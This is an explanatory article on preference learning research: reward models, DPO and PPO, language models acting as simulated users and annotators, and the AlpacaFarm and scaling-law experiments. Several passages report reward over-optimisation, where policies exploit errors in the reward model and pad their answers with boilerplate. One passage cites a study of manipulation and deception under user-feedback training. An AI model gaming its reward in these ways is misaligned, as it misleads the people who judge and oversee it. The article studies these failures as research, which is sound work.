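# Language models as simulated users and starting policies in preference learning research

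## What is preference learning research, and where do language models stand in for people?

Preference learning is a family of methods for training a language model on judgements of which answers are better. AI companies use it to turn a program that continues text into an assistant that answers questions. Researchers study which of these methods work, how much data they need and how they fail. In the early experiments the judgements came from people, mostly contractors who read several answers and said which they preferred. People are slow and cost money, so much of the research now uses language models instead. One model writes the questions, another picks the better answer, and a third grades the finished assistant. Sometimes one model does all three jobs and is also the model being trained.

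### Base models, assistants and preference pairs

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next *token* (a word or part of a word) given the text so far. A *base model* has been trained only to predict tokens, on a very large body of text. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, because web pages also contain lists of questions. An *instruction-tuned model* is a base model that developers have trained further to answer requests as an assistant, usually by having it imitate good answers and often by also using preference learning.

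The further training makes a large difference. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned OpenAI's base model GPT-3 into an assistant, InstructGPT, and asked contractors to compare the two. The contractors preferred InstructGPT's answer 85% of the time, and 71% when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. They preferred even a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

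The basic unit of data in preference learning is the *preference pair*, which consists of a prompt $x$, the answer $y_w$ that an annotator chose, and the answer $y_l$ that the annotator rejected (the letters stand for "win" and "lose"). *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores. But the contractors who labelled data for Ouyang and colleagues agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, even though they had passed a screening test and had detailed instructions. An artificial annotator that agrees with people about that often is therefore doing as well as a person.

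### From choices to scores

If annotators disagree a quarter of the time, a theory of their choices has to deal in probabilities. Most researchers use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that each answer has a hidden score, or reward, $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

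Here $y_1 \succ y_2$ means that the annotator prefers $y_1$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose answer A has a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1. The difference is 1 and $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$, so annotators should pick A in about 73 of 100 comparisons. With a difference of 3, they should pick it in about 95. Scores of 12 and 11 also give 73, because the difference is still 1, so the scale has no natural zero. Ouyang and colleagues set one by shifting all the scores so that the answers their contractors had written averaged 0.

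A *reward model* is a network that learns such scores from preference labels and can then score any answer. Researchers usually build it from a language model by replacing the final layer, which predicts words, with one that outputs a single value. They then adjust its parameters to minimise $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, averaged over the pairs. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator picked A and 1.31 if the annotator picked B, so a choice that the current scores make unlikely changes the parameters more.

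The formula implies that annotators almost never err once the difference between two answers' scores is big enough. Christiano and colleagues doubted this and assumed that 10% of human answers are random, which caps any predicted preference at 95%. Because the formula gives each answer a single score, it also cannot represent someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) does without a reward function, but most papers use one.

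### What the training maximises

Researchers borrow the word *policy* from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and reward. Here it means the model in training. The *starting policy* is that model as it stands when preference training begins. The *reference policy* is a frozen model, usually a copy of the starting policy, that serves as an anchor. Training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that maximise

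$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

- $x$ is a prompt from the dataset $D$, and $y$ is an answer that the policy $\pi_\theta$ writes to it. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over both.
- $r_\phi(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for that answer. Its parameters $\phi$ stay fixed at this stage.
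- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy.
- $\mathrm{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence: the average, over the policy's own answers, of $\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as they part.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that sets the price of moving away.

With $\beta = 0.1$, an answer that is 148 times as probable under the policy as under the reference policy has $0.1 \times \log 148 \approx 0.5$ subtracted from its reward.

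Without that penalty the policy would drift towards whatever scores highest, and a reward model is reliable only on answers like those it learned from. A textbook, *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), warns that a poor reward model can greatly affect what the policy learns. *Over-optimisation* occurs when raising the reward model's score makes answers worse by the standard the score should represent. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic describe it in *Constitutional AI*. Models they trained for too long answered harmful requests too harshly, or padded their replies with boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

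The objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take over from earlier work:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\Big)$$

$Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The ideal policy is the reference policy with its answers reweighted. At $\beta = 0.1$, an extra 0.2 of reward multiplies an answer's odds against a rival by $e^2 \approx 7.4$; at $\beta = 1$, it multiplies them by only about 1.2. An answer that is very unlikely under the reference policy stays rare unless its reward is very high, so the ideal policy would still depend on the starting model even if the reward model were perfect.

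Three algorithms turn up again and again, and the easiest way to tell them apart is by the data they need.

*PPO* (proximal policy optimisation) needs prompts, a trained reward model and a steady supply of new answers from the current policy. The reward model scores each answer, and PPO shifts the policy towards the answers that scored highly, in steps of limited size. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts and no new human labels at this stage.

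*DPO* (direct preference optimisation) needs a fixed set of preference pairs and a reference policy, but no separate reward model and no fresh answers. Rafailov and colleagues solved the equation above for $r$ and put the result into the Bradley–Terry formula, where $Z(x)$ cancels because both answers share a prompt. What remains is a loss for the policy itself, in which the reference policy keeps the KL penalty in force implicitly, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out:

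$$-\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big), \qquad s(y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

This is the reward model's loss with $s(y)$ in place of the learned score. $s(y)$ is positive when an answer is more probable under the policy than under the reference policy, and negative when it is less probable.

KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation) needs only single answers labelled desirable or undesirable, which is what a thumbs-up button produces, rather than preference pairs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) based its loss on an account by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky of how people value gains and losses. When they split each preference pair into two examples, KTO still matched or beat DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters.

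### One experiment, job by job

About 40 human contractors filled nearly every role in the InstructGPT experiment, so it is a good guide to the roles that models can take over.

OpenAI began training GPT-3 to follow instructions by collecting prompts, most of which came from customers who typed requests into its test interface. Contractors wrote the earliest prompts because customers seldom sent GPT-3 anything that looked like an instruction. A *simulated user* is a language model that writes the user's side of a conversation, gives the user's feedback, or both. A *role-playing simulator* is an instruction-tuned model prompted to act as a user. A *fine-tuned simulator* is a model trained on what real users wrote so that it produces user turns. For single questions, a stored list of real prompts is often enough. In a longer conversation, the user's second message depends on the assistant's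 first answer, so a stored list can't supply replies to what a new policy writes.

The experiment then needed a starting policy. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors write good answers and trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. A research group today can download an instruction-tuned model instead, which replaces the people who wrote the demonstrations. Often, somebody else has also already trained that model on preferences, using labels the group has never seen.

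A contractor then ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs of answers to compare. The reward model learned from such rankings on 33,000 prompts. A *simulated annotator* is a language model that does the contractor's job. It is given a prompt and two answers, and it picks the better answer.

The reinforcement learning itself involved no people. PPO took its rewards from the reward model, so a model was already standing in for human judgement. Bai and colleagues make this point about the whole approach.

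Finally, contractors compared the finished model's answers with those of a fixed baseline, on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. A model's *win rate* is the share of comparisons in which annotators prefer its answer to another model's. A *judge model*, which is a language model that scores or compares other models' outputs for training or evaluation, can replace the annotators in these comparisons.

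The contractors stood in for the customers, and Ouyang and colleagues concede that someone who has only read a prompt may misjudge what its writer wanted. A simulated annotator that imitates contractors is therefore two steps removed from the customers.

One model can fill several of these roles at once. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on feedback from simulated users. In most of their settings, that feedback also came from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Even different models from the same family have much the same data and training, so they may share errors. If the annotator and the judge both favour long answers, for example, the policy will learn to write longer answers, the judge will score this as an improvement, and the bias won't show in the results.

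### Stand-ins before 2023

Researchers on spoken dialogue systems met this problem twenty years ago. They were building telephone services to book flights and wanted them to learn by trial and error when to ask a question and when to confirm an answer. Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues (2006) explain in *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques for Reinforcement-Learning of Dialogue Management* why recordings of real calls were not enough for this. A typical collection held about a thousand dialogues, while one research system distinguished some $10^{87}$ possible dialogue states. A recording also cannot show how a caller would have reacted to a question the system never asked.

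Researchers therefore simulated the caller. Some early simulators followed fixed rules, which cannot reproduce the variety of real behaviour. Statistical simulators used probabilities estimated from recordings. The simplest of these, the bigram model, considered only the system's last question, so it could give New York as its point of departure and, one question later, as its destination. Other designs used hand-written rules to keep the caller's goal constant and probabilities to vary the caller's behaviour. In 2007, Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues built a simulator without any training data, described in *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System*, and their dialogue system then did well in a large trial with human subjects. They set the simulator's parameters by hand, according to *Statistical User Simulation with a Hidden Agenda*.

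A simulator can be good enough without being fitted to data, but a poor one can be badly misleading. In 2005 Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues, in *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies*, built three simulated callers from the same 697 recorded dialogues and had a booking system learn a strategy from each. They awarded points for every travel detail the system obtained and confirmed, and subtracted one for every action it took. The strategy learned from the bigram caller scored 129.9 with that same caller, well above the 108.2 that the best handcrafted strategy had earned with real people, but only 62.9 with the most elaborate of the three callers. Most groups at the time trained and tested on one simulator, so they would have missed this drop. Strategies learned from the better simulators still performed well with the bigram caller.

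Christiano and colleagues used a different kind of stand-in for people, one that involved no language. They trained policies to play Atari games and move simulated robots, tasks that come with a numerical reward. They hid this reward from the policies and asked people to choose between video clips one or two seconds long. In parallel runs, a "synthetic oracle" made of a few lines of code chose the clip with the higher true reward. On the robot tasks, human labels were between half as efficient and just as efficient as the oracle's. On most of the Atari games, they did about as well as the oracle's or slightly worse.

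Two exceptions favoured human labels and one favoured the oracle's. A four-legged robot learned better from people, who had instructions to prefer clips in which it stood upright. The policy for a driving game also learned better from people, because they gave credit for any progress towards passing another car. With the oracle's labels, the policy for the game Q\*bert did nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning, but with human labels it never cleared the first level. This evidence is rough, since each human result is a single run and each oracle result is an average of three or five runs.

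Constitutional AI used a language model instead of human annotators to judge which answers were less harmful. Bai and colleagues wanted an assistant that declines harmful requests and explains why, instead of dodging them. They had a helpful model criticise and rewrite its own harmful answers, then trained a base model on the rewrites to get their starting policy. That policy wrote two answers to each of 182,831 prompts. Another model (a base model in the main experiments) then received the conversation, the two answers as options A and B, and a written principle for choosing the less harmful one, drawn at random from a list of 16. The label was the pair of probabilities that this model gave to "A" and "B", so it also recorded how close the choice was. They trained one reward model on these labels and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness.

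The final test used human judges again. Crowdworkers talked to the assistants and rated the new one as more harmless than an assistant whose harmlessness labels had come from people. As Bai and colleagues discuss, the comparison somewhat favored the new assistant because they told the crowdworkers to mark down evasive answers, while the annotators who produced the older labels had no such instruction and probably rewarded evasion.

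### Building an assistant or predicting an experiment

Bai and colleagues used artificial judgements to build a better assistant. For that purpose, the labels don't have to match what contractors would have chosen, and a label more careful than a tired contractor's is welcome. The finished assistant is what matters, and people can test it by using it.

Christiano and colleagues also used their oracle to test the parts of their method by removing them one at a time, with the oracle giving the labels in all of these tests. The tests were meant to show which parts matter when people give the labels, not to produce game-playing programs. They succeed only if the same tests with people would have given the same results.

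It is easy to confuse training a good assistant with finding out which training methods work best on human labels. Users may like an assistant trained on a model's labels even if DPO's advantage over PPO on those labels would not hold on human ones. A simulator that ranks training methods correctly may also still produce an assistant that isn't worth using. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) is unusually clear about its goal, which is "not to train a good model with simulated data" but to learn which methods would do best with human labels. It flips a quarter of its simulated training labels at random to imitate human inconsistency, though this would harm a model meant for use as a product.

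Prediction is the harder aim to check, because checking it requires the experiment with people that the simulation was meant to replace. Christiano and colleagues ran that experiment. The oracle results alone would have been roughly right about most of the games, but would have wrongly suggested that the method could learn Q\*bert from human feedback.

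## Can preference labels from a model replace human labels when training methods are compared?

Dubois and colleagues trained one starting language model with several methods, once on labels from simulated annotators and once on labels from crowdworkers, to see whether the methods ranked in the same order. The two rankings mostly agreed. But the evidence is weaker than the headline correlation suggests, and training on labels from the simulator that got the order right produced an assistant that people liked no better than the starting model.

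### Thirteen annotators and a coin

The starting policy was LLaMA 7B, a base model from Meta, fine-tuned on 10,000 demonstrations. It wrote two answers to each of another 10,000 instructions, and annotators picked the better answer in each pair.

To collect human labels, Dubois and colleagues tested 34 crowdworkers and kept the 16 who agreed with the researchers' own labels more than 70% of the time. They later dropped one whose agreement with GPT-4 was around 50%, the rate expected from guessing. This is a reasonable way to catch a careless worker, but it also nudges the human labels towards the model's.

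The simulated labels came from thirteen combinations of a model and a prompt. Five used GPT-4, four used ChatGPT and four used Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. The prompts differed in format, worked examples and the number of pairs labelled at once. One told GPT-4 to favour long answers and another to favour short ones. The researchers shuffled the order of the two answers because the models tended to choose whichever came first.

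The random flips came on top of this, for training labels only. In practice, Dubois and colleagues replaced half the labels with a coin toss, which has the same effect as flipping a quarter of them and halves the bill. If a share $p$ of the pool's labels would favour answer A, the share after flipping is

$$0.75\,p + 0.25\,(1-p) = 0.25 + 0.5\,p$$

The flips add noise without changing which answer the pool prefers on average. But even a unanimous preference becomes a 75 to 25 split. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that split corresponds to a reward difference of only about 1.1, so the flips also bring the scores that a reward model learns closer together.

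Simulated training labels cost \$6 per thousand, compared with \$300 for human ones. Simulated labels for evaluation, none of which were flipped, cost \$12 per thousand. The crowdworkers' training labels cost \$3,000 in total, and their evaluations cost another \$242 per finished model.

### Two rankings, side by side

Each trained model answered 805 instructions, and annotators compared its answers with those of Davinci003. Simulated annotators judged the models trained on simulated labels, and crowdworkers judged those trained on human labels. The table gives the win rates for the systems that Dubois and colleagues trained themselves and ran in both the simulated and human versions of the experiment.

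| System | Simulated labels and judges | Human labels and judges |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best-of-1024 | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| 52,000 demonstrations, no preference labels | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| Starting policy (10,000 demonstrations) | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Fine-tuning on the chosen answers | 36.6% | 37.9% |

*Best-of-n* sampling draws *n* answers to a prompt and returns the one with the highest reward-model score, without changing the policy. *Expert iteration* fine-tunes the policy on answers selected this way.

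Dubois and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.98 between rankings of eleven systems based on model labels and human labels. The systems include GPT-4 and the raw LLaMA 7B, which they evaluated but didn't train, and which almost any judge would rank in the right order. Among the six systems they did train, the correlation is 0.94, equivalent to swapping one pair of neighbours in the ranking.

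Only four of the six methods used preference labels. The evidence that simulated training labels rank methods as human labels do is therefore that these four ranked in the same order with both kinds of labels, which would happen by chance one time in 24. DPO, which is not among the four, tied with PPO at 46.8% in simulation but has no human result. Two other methods did badly in simulation, and the researchers never tried them on human labels, so nobody knows whether they would also have done badly with those.

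There were two mismatches. Crowdworkers preferred the model trained on 10,000 demonstrations to the one trained on 52,000, while the simulated judges ranked them the other way round. Each win rate has an uncertainty of about 1.7 points, so this reversal could easily be due to chance.

The other mismatch is bigger. Crowdworkers put PPO slightly ahead of ChatGPT (55.1% against 52.9%), while the simulated annotators put ChatGPT far ahead (61.4% against 46.8%). Dubois and colleagues don't count this as a major mistake, since nobody expects a 7-billion-parameter model to beat ChatGPT. They attribute it to length. They had told ChatGPT to stay under 1,000 characters, and both kinds of annotator tended to prefer longer answers (crowdworkers chose the longer one 62% of the time and simulated annotators 64%). The simulated ranking may well be more sensible, but it still fails to predict the human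 ranking, which is what the simulator is meant to do.

### Why label agreement was not enough

The pool of thirteen simulated annotators agreed with the majority vote of three crowdworkers 65% of the time, and a fourth crowdworker did so 66% of the time. Some single GPT-4 prompts did at least as well as the pool, and the best reached 68%. If agreement with people were the only criterion for choosing a simulated annotator, one good GPT-4 prompt could have replaced the pool and its random label flips.

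Dubois and colleagues also tested whether simulated labels reproduce over-optimisation. With human labels, optimising harder against the reward model (more PPO steps, or a larger *n* in best-of-*n*) raised the win rate at first and then lowered it. The noisy pool of simulated annotators produced the same rise and fall, but with the single GPT-4 annotator the win rate kept climbing. That annotator also made best-of-1024 look much better than PPO, although people had preferred PPO. Anyone relying on it would have picked the wrong method and run it for too long.

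The two simulators differ in how consistent their labels are. The researchers measured how often one label differed from the majority of three others from the same source. The rate was 0.35 for crowdworkers, 0.1 for the GPT-4 annotator, 0.26 for the pool without the flips, and 0.43 for the pool with them. A reward model can closely imitate a very consistent annotator, so the answers it scores highest are the ones the annotator would choose. Noisy labels leave more errors in the reward model, and optimizing hard for high scores then finds answers that score well because of those errors.

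When the researchers tested the label flips and the set of thirteen annotators separately, they found that the flips were mainly responsible for over-optimisation. It occurred with a single GPT-4 prompt with flips, but not with the thirteen annotators without flips.

The simulator's makers tried flip rates of 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%, and chose 25% because it was the lowest rate at which over-optimisation appeared. The simulator therefore shows over-optimisation partly because they tuned it to do so. The ranking of the methods is better evidence, since they did not choose the flip rate to produce it.

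Randomly flipping labels also can't correct a systematic difference in taste. A textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), gives the rule of thumb that human data is "high-noise and low-bias". Flips can make a model's labels as noisy as human ones, but they don't reduce the bias. Dubois and colleagues estimated that bias by comparing the majority of four simulated labels with the majority of four human ones. The two differed on 38% of pairs for the pool of simulated annotators and 33% for one of the best GPT-4 annotators. They call this bias low, but that is hard to judge because they set the human figure to zero by definition, and two separate groups of four crowdworkers would surely also disagree on some pairs.

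#### A faithful simulator trains a worse assistant

The last experiment asked whether the models trained in simulation were any good. Crowdworkers compared their answers with Davinci003's:

- PPO on human labels won 55% of comparisons.
- PPO on labels from the single GPT-4 annotator won 50%.
- The starting policy won 44%.
- PPO on labels from the noisy pool won 43%.

Dubois and colleagues call this a trade-off between faithfulness and performance. The labels that best reproduce the problems with human feedback also produce the worst model, so the consistent GPT-4 labels are the better choice for a researcher who wants a usable assistant.

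According to the simulated judges, PPO trained on the noisy pool's labels had gained ten points over the starting policy, but people found no gain. The same simulator correctly predicted that PPO would perform best once the researchers retrained it on human labels, so its forecasts held for the methods even though they failed for the models trained on its own labels.

Simulated labels were also a poor substitute for human labels in choosing training settings. The best strength for the KL penalty, $\beta$, was 0.02 with human labels and 0.002 with simulated ones. The researchers attributed this tenfold difference to the scale of the reward scores. A narrower range of scores would lower the best $\beta$, because the same penalty weighs more heavily against a smaller reward. AlpacaFarm is therefore some help in choosing between PPO and expert iteration, but much less in choosing $\beta$.

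### A reward model in the human's place

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) treats a large reward model's scores as the true reward, so its labels don't need to imitate those of human annotators. This "gold" model labels pairs of answers, a second reward model (the proxy) learns from those labels, and the policy trains against the proxy. Because the gold model can score any answer at almost no cost, the experimenters can track how the proxy reward diverges from the true reward at every step. Doing this with human labels would take a huge number of comparisons.

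The gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT experiment, and the proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs, always choosing the answer it scored higher, so the labels had no noise. The policy was then optimised against the proxy with either best-of-*n* or PPO.

They measured how far the policy had moved as $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the square root of its divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-*n* the divergence follows from *n* alone, as $\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$, which is about 6 for a thousand answers. Gold reward then followed two simple curves:

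$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how fast gold reward rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the gains shrink. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty, and both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two curves.) The best-of-*n* curve peaks at $d = \alpha / 2\beta$. With made-up values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the peak falls at $d = 2.5$, a divergence of 6.25, or roughly 1,400 answers per prompt. Drawing more answers than that would make the chosen one worse on average, while its proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using results up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it still held when they checked it at up to $n = 60{,}000$.

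They also found that:

- Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so gold reward held up for longer.
- With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance.
- A policy of 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one of 1.2 billion, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same distance.
- A KL penalty worked like stopping early. It did not raise the gold reward available at a given distance, though they warn that this could depend heavily on their settings.

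More preference data also helped, but the effect was less regular. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues gave no explicit law for this effect.

The same rise and fall appears in methods that don't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to DPO and similar methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold reward. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in $d$, which Gao and colleagues had used for best-of-*n*, fit about as well as the formula, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula.

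Gao and colleagues saw over-optimisation with noise-free labels, whereas Dubois and colleagues saw it in AlpacaFarm only after adding noise. The most likely reason is that a proxy can be wrong because it has too little capacity or data, as well as because its labels are noisy. Many of the proxies in the gold experiments were far smaller than the model they were imitating. If this explanation is right, the amount of over-optimisation in a simulation depends on the experimenter's choices, and we can't learn much from either experiment about how early it would start with real annotators.

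#### What the gold model leaves out

Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their set-up is that it measures only the gap between the proxy and the labels, not the gap between the labels and what people want. A human labeller may choose an answer that only looks right, but the experiment can't capture this kind of error because it treats the gold model's preferences as correct. They also worry that reward models may resemble one another, since all of theirs had the GPT-3 architecture. If a proxy shares the gold model's mistakes, those mistakes don't lower the gold score, which would make over-optimisation look milder than it is.

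Researchers still use model-generated preference labels to compare training methods, now with larger models. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) built a simulated human labeller from Gemini 1.5 Pro, with a reward model fitted to real human feedback, and used it to train 9-billion-parameter Gemma models. Their algorithm continually updates the reward model and the policy, and selects pairs of responses for which the preference is uncertain. With fewer than 20,000 simulated choices, it matched ordinary training on 200,000. They extrapolate that at a million choices, the algorithm would need a thousand times fewer than ordinary training.

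The model that stood in for people when supplying the choices also calculated the win rates. Asghari and colleagues argue that because this model is much larger than the policies, its choices are complex enough to make the results more likely to carry over to people. That is plausible for the comparison between algorithms. The size of the saving is less certain to carry over, because AlpacaFarm's ranking of methods stayed the same when people replaced the model, but its numbers changed.

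These simulators also differ in how they add noise to the labels. Gao and colleagues add none, and AlpacaFarm flips labels equally often on easy and hard pairs. Asghari and colleagues draw each choice from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, so most of the "errors" fall on pairs that are nearly tied. *DxHF* (2025) does something similar, with an adjustable rationality parameter that sets how reliably the annotator picks the better text. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) records close pairs as ties, with the threshold set so that 27.5% of comparisons are ties, roughly the rate on Arena, a website where people vote between models.

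Replacing human labels with a model's labels could change which method performs best. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026), DPO was the most sensitive to label noise of the methods tested. A simulator that produces noisier labels than real annotators would therefore make DPO look worse than it would with human labels, even if every method used the same simulated labels.

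### Later comparisons with people

In *PRISM-X*, the largest of the later tests, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot answers two years earlier. Each participant talked to four models without knowing which was which. The first was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as Meta released it. The second had further DPO training on everybody's earlier ratings, and the third was trained with a version of DPO that also learns about each individual. The fourth was Llama without further training, but with a description of the user in its prompt. GPT-4o then simulated each participant from that person's profile.

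People ranked the personalised DPO model first, then the pooled one, then plain Llama, with the prompted model last. GPT-4o gave the same order when it held its own conversations, but swapped the top two when it ranked transcripts of the real conversations. The estimated strengths of the four models correlated with the human ones at 0.98 and 0.99, but with only four points, this is weaker evidence of agreement than the high values suggest.

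The swap is more informative than the correlations. People hardly distinguished the two models. Their ratings of the two differed by 1.46 points out of 100, and the difference in how often each came first was not significant. But someone developing such a method wants to know whether individual training beats pooled training, and the answer depended on which simulation was used.

The simulation predicted individual preferences poorly. It picked the participant's favourite of four models 40% of the time from the real transcripts and 32% of the time from its own conversations, compared with 25% for guessing. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on the favourite 69% of the time. The simulator can still get the overall order right because Kirk and colleagues averaged over 1,855 trials, so random errors cancel. Averaging would not remove errors that consistently favour one model, however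 large the sample.

The experiment also covers only half of what AlpacaFarm set out to test, because Kirk and colleagues trained all their models on human ratings and simulated only the judging. The evidence on whether simulated training labels rank methods correctly still comes mainly from the four methods tested in 2023.

Smaller tests have given mixed results. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation* compared a model judge with human judges on six pairings of training methods and baselines, and both preferred the same one in every pairing. The full study had forty such comparisons, and the paper estimates that repeating them with people would take about 20,000 judgements.

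*A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) compares two ways of learning a user's writing style from their edits to summaries, both using prompts and no training. When GPT-4o did the editing, both methods beat the baseline after a single summary and then stopped improving. When people did it, only one method improved over the session, and the participants in that group seemed to be just cutting sentences. Only 30 of 76 recruits remained after exclusions, spread over three groups, so the study is weak evidence about which method is better. It does show that a simulation can produce a clear result when the human data are too messy to interpret easily.

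#### Harder tasks and particular people

Despite the AlpacaFarm result, papers still validate simulated annotators on label agreement alone. *PanicToCalm* (2025), on a counselling assistant for panic attacks, used GPT-4o to choose between answers and checked 50 of its choices against three experts, whose majority it matched 88% of the time. That agreement is good, but it doesn't show whether the training methods would have ranked the same way on the experts' labels.

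Work on search engines shows that matching human labels and ranking systems as human labels do are separate questions. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025) compared ways of having a model judge whether a document answers a query. Asking the model to choose between two documents matched human labels best. A method that graded each document separately was consistently best or second best at ranking whole search systems as human labels rank them.

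*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) makes the agreement check more rigorous with a statistical test of whether a model can replace a human annotator. According to *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), the test leaves out one annotator at a time. Its outcome depends heavily on the task, and it becomes unreliable when the human annotators often disagree. Agreement between crowdworkers on general preference labels is 66%, so the test may be unreliable for them.

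Annotating translations is harder than choosing the better of two chatbot answers, since annotators have to find and mark the errors. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* cites earlier work in which human annotators agreed more with each other than with models about where the errors were. It also cites a test of 11 models on 20 language tasks, in which the models' labels were closer to those of non-experts than to those of experts. A simulator checked against crowdworkers, as AlpacaFarm was, may therefore do worse as a substitute for doctors or programmers.

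Individual taste is even harder to predict. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) tried to predict the judgements of particular evaluators on a task where guessing would be right a third of the time. A general model judge scored 45% on harmlessness and 50% on helpfulness. Showing it examples of the evaluator's own judgements added 2.8 and 1.4 points, averaged over all set-ups, including some poor ones. *TellOnce* (2026) did better on a narrower task, simulating the corrections that five AI researchers gave to coding assistants. When a researcher had made a correction, the simulated feedback recovered the preference behind it about two-thirds of the time. That might be accurate enough for a rough comparison of methods that learn from corrections, but about a third of the preferences would be missing or wrong.

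### What the 2023 result rests on

Dubois and colleagues list several limits of their study. One is that their human labels came from a final count of 13 crowdworkers, whose tastes may not be typical. This is probably the least worrying limit, because Kirk and colleagues recovered a broad ranking of models with hundreds of people from around the world.

The instructions were simple and took a single turn. In the later *PRISM-X* experiment, GPT-4o agreed less with individual people when it had to hold the conversation as well as judge it, with the rank correlation falling from 0.22 to 0.11.

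AlpacaFarm also assumes that the labeller is much stronger than the model being trained. GPT-4 was far ahead of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, and the experiments by Asghari and colleagues and by Kirk and colleagues have a similar gap. A company training its best model has no stronger one to use as a labeller. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the case where one model does both jobs to future work. Their annotators also favoured answers from the model doing the annotating, a bias that would do more damage in that case.

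Every model fine-tuned in the study began as LLaMA 7B. In human evaluations, fine-tuning on demonstrations raised its win rate from 7% to 44% before any preference labels were used, and the best preference method added another 11 points. The ranking of preference methods therefore compares gains of at most 11 points over one particular starting policy.

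## How much does the starting model decide?

Dubois and colleagues fine-tuned a base model to get their starting policy, but many later researchers, including Kirk and colleagues and Williams and colleagues, began with an assistant Meta had already trained. The starting model can matter more than the preference method. Training easily reinforces behaviour the starting model already shows fairly often, but behaviour it almost never shows may be missing from the training data. In mathematics, some starting models improved even when their rewards were random.

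### Why researchers download an assistant

Cost used to be the main reason, because contractors first had to write thousands of demonstrations, as they did for InstructGPT. Public collections of demonstrations have since made this step cheap, and small models need little computing. Dubois and colleagues needed less than two hours on one eight-GPU machine for most of their methods.

A small research group still can't easily match a released model. *Ambiguity Awareness Optimization* (2025) and *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* (2025) propose new preference methods, and both describe released instruction-tuned models as stronger starting points than the ones fine-tuned for their own experiments.

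Preference training also needs usable answers from the first step. If both responses in a pair come from a raw base model that follows the question with more questions, the label gives almost no information about what a good answer looks like.

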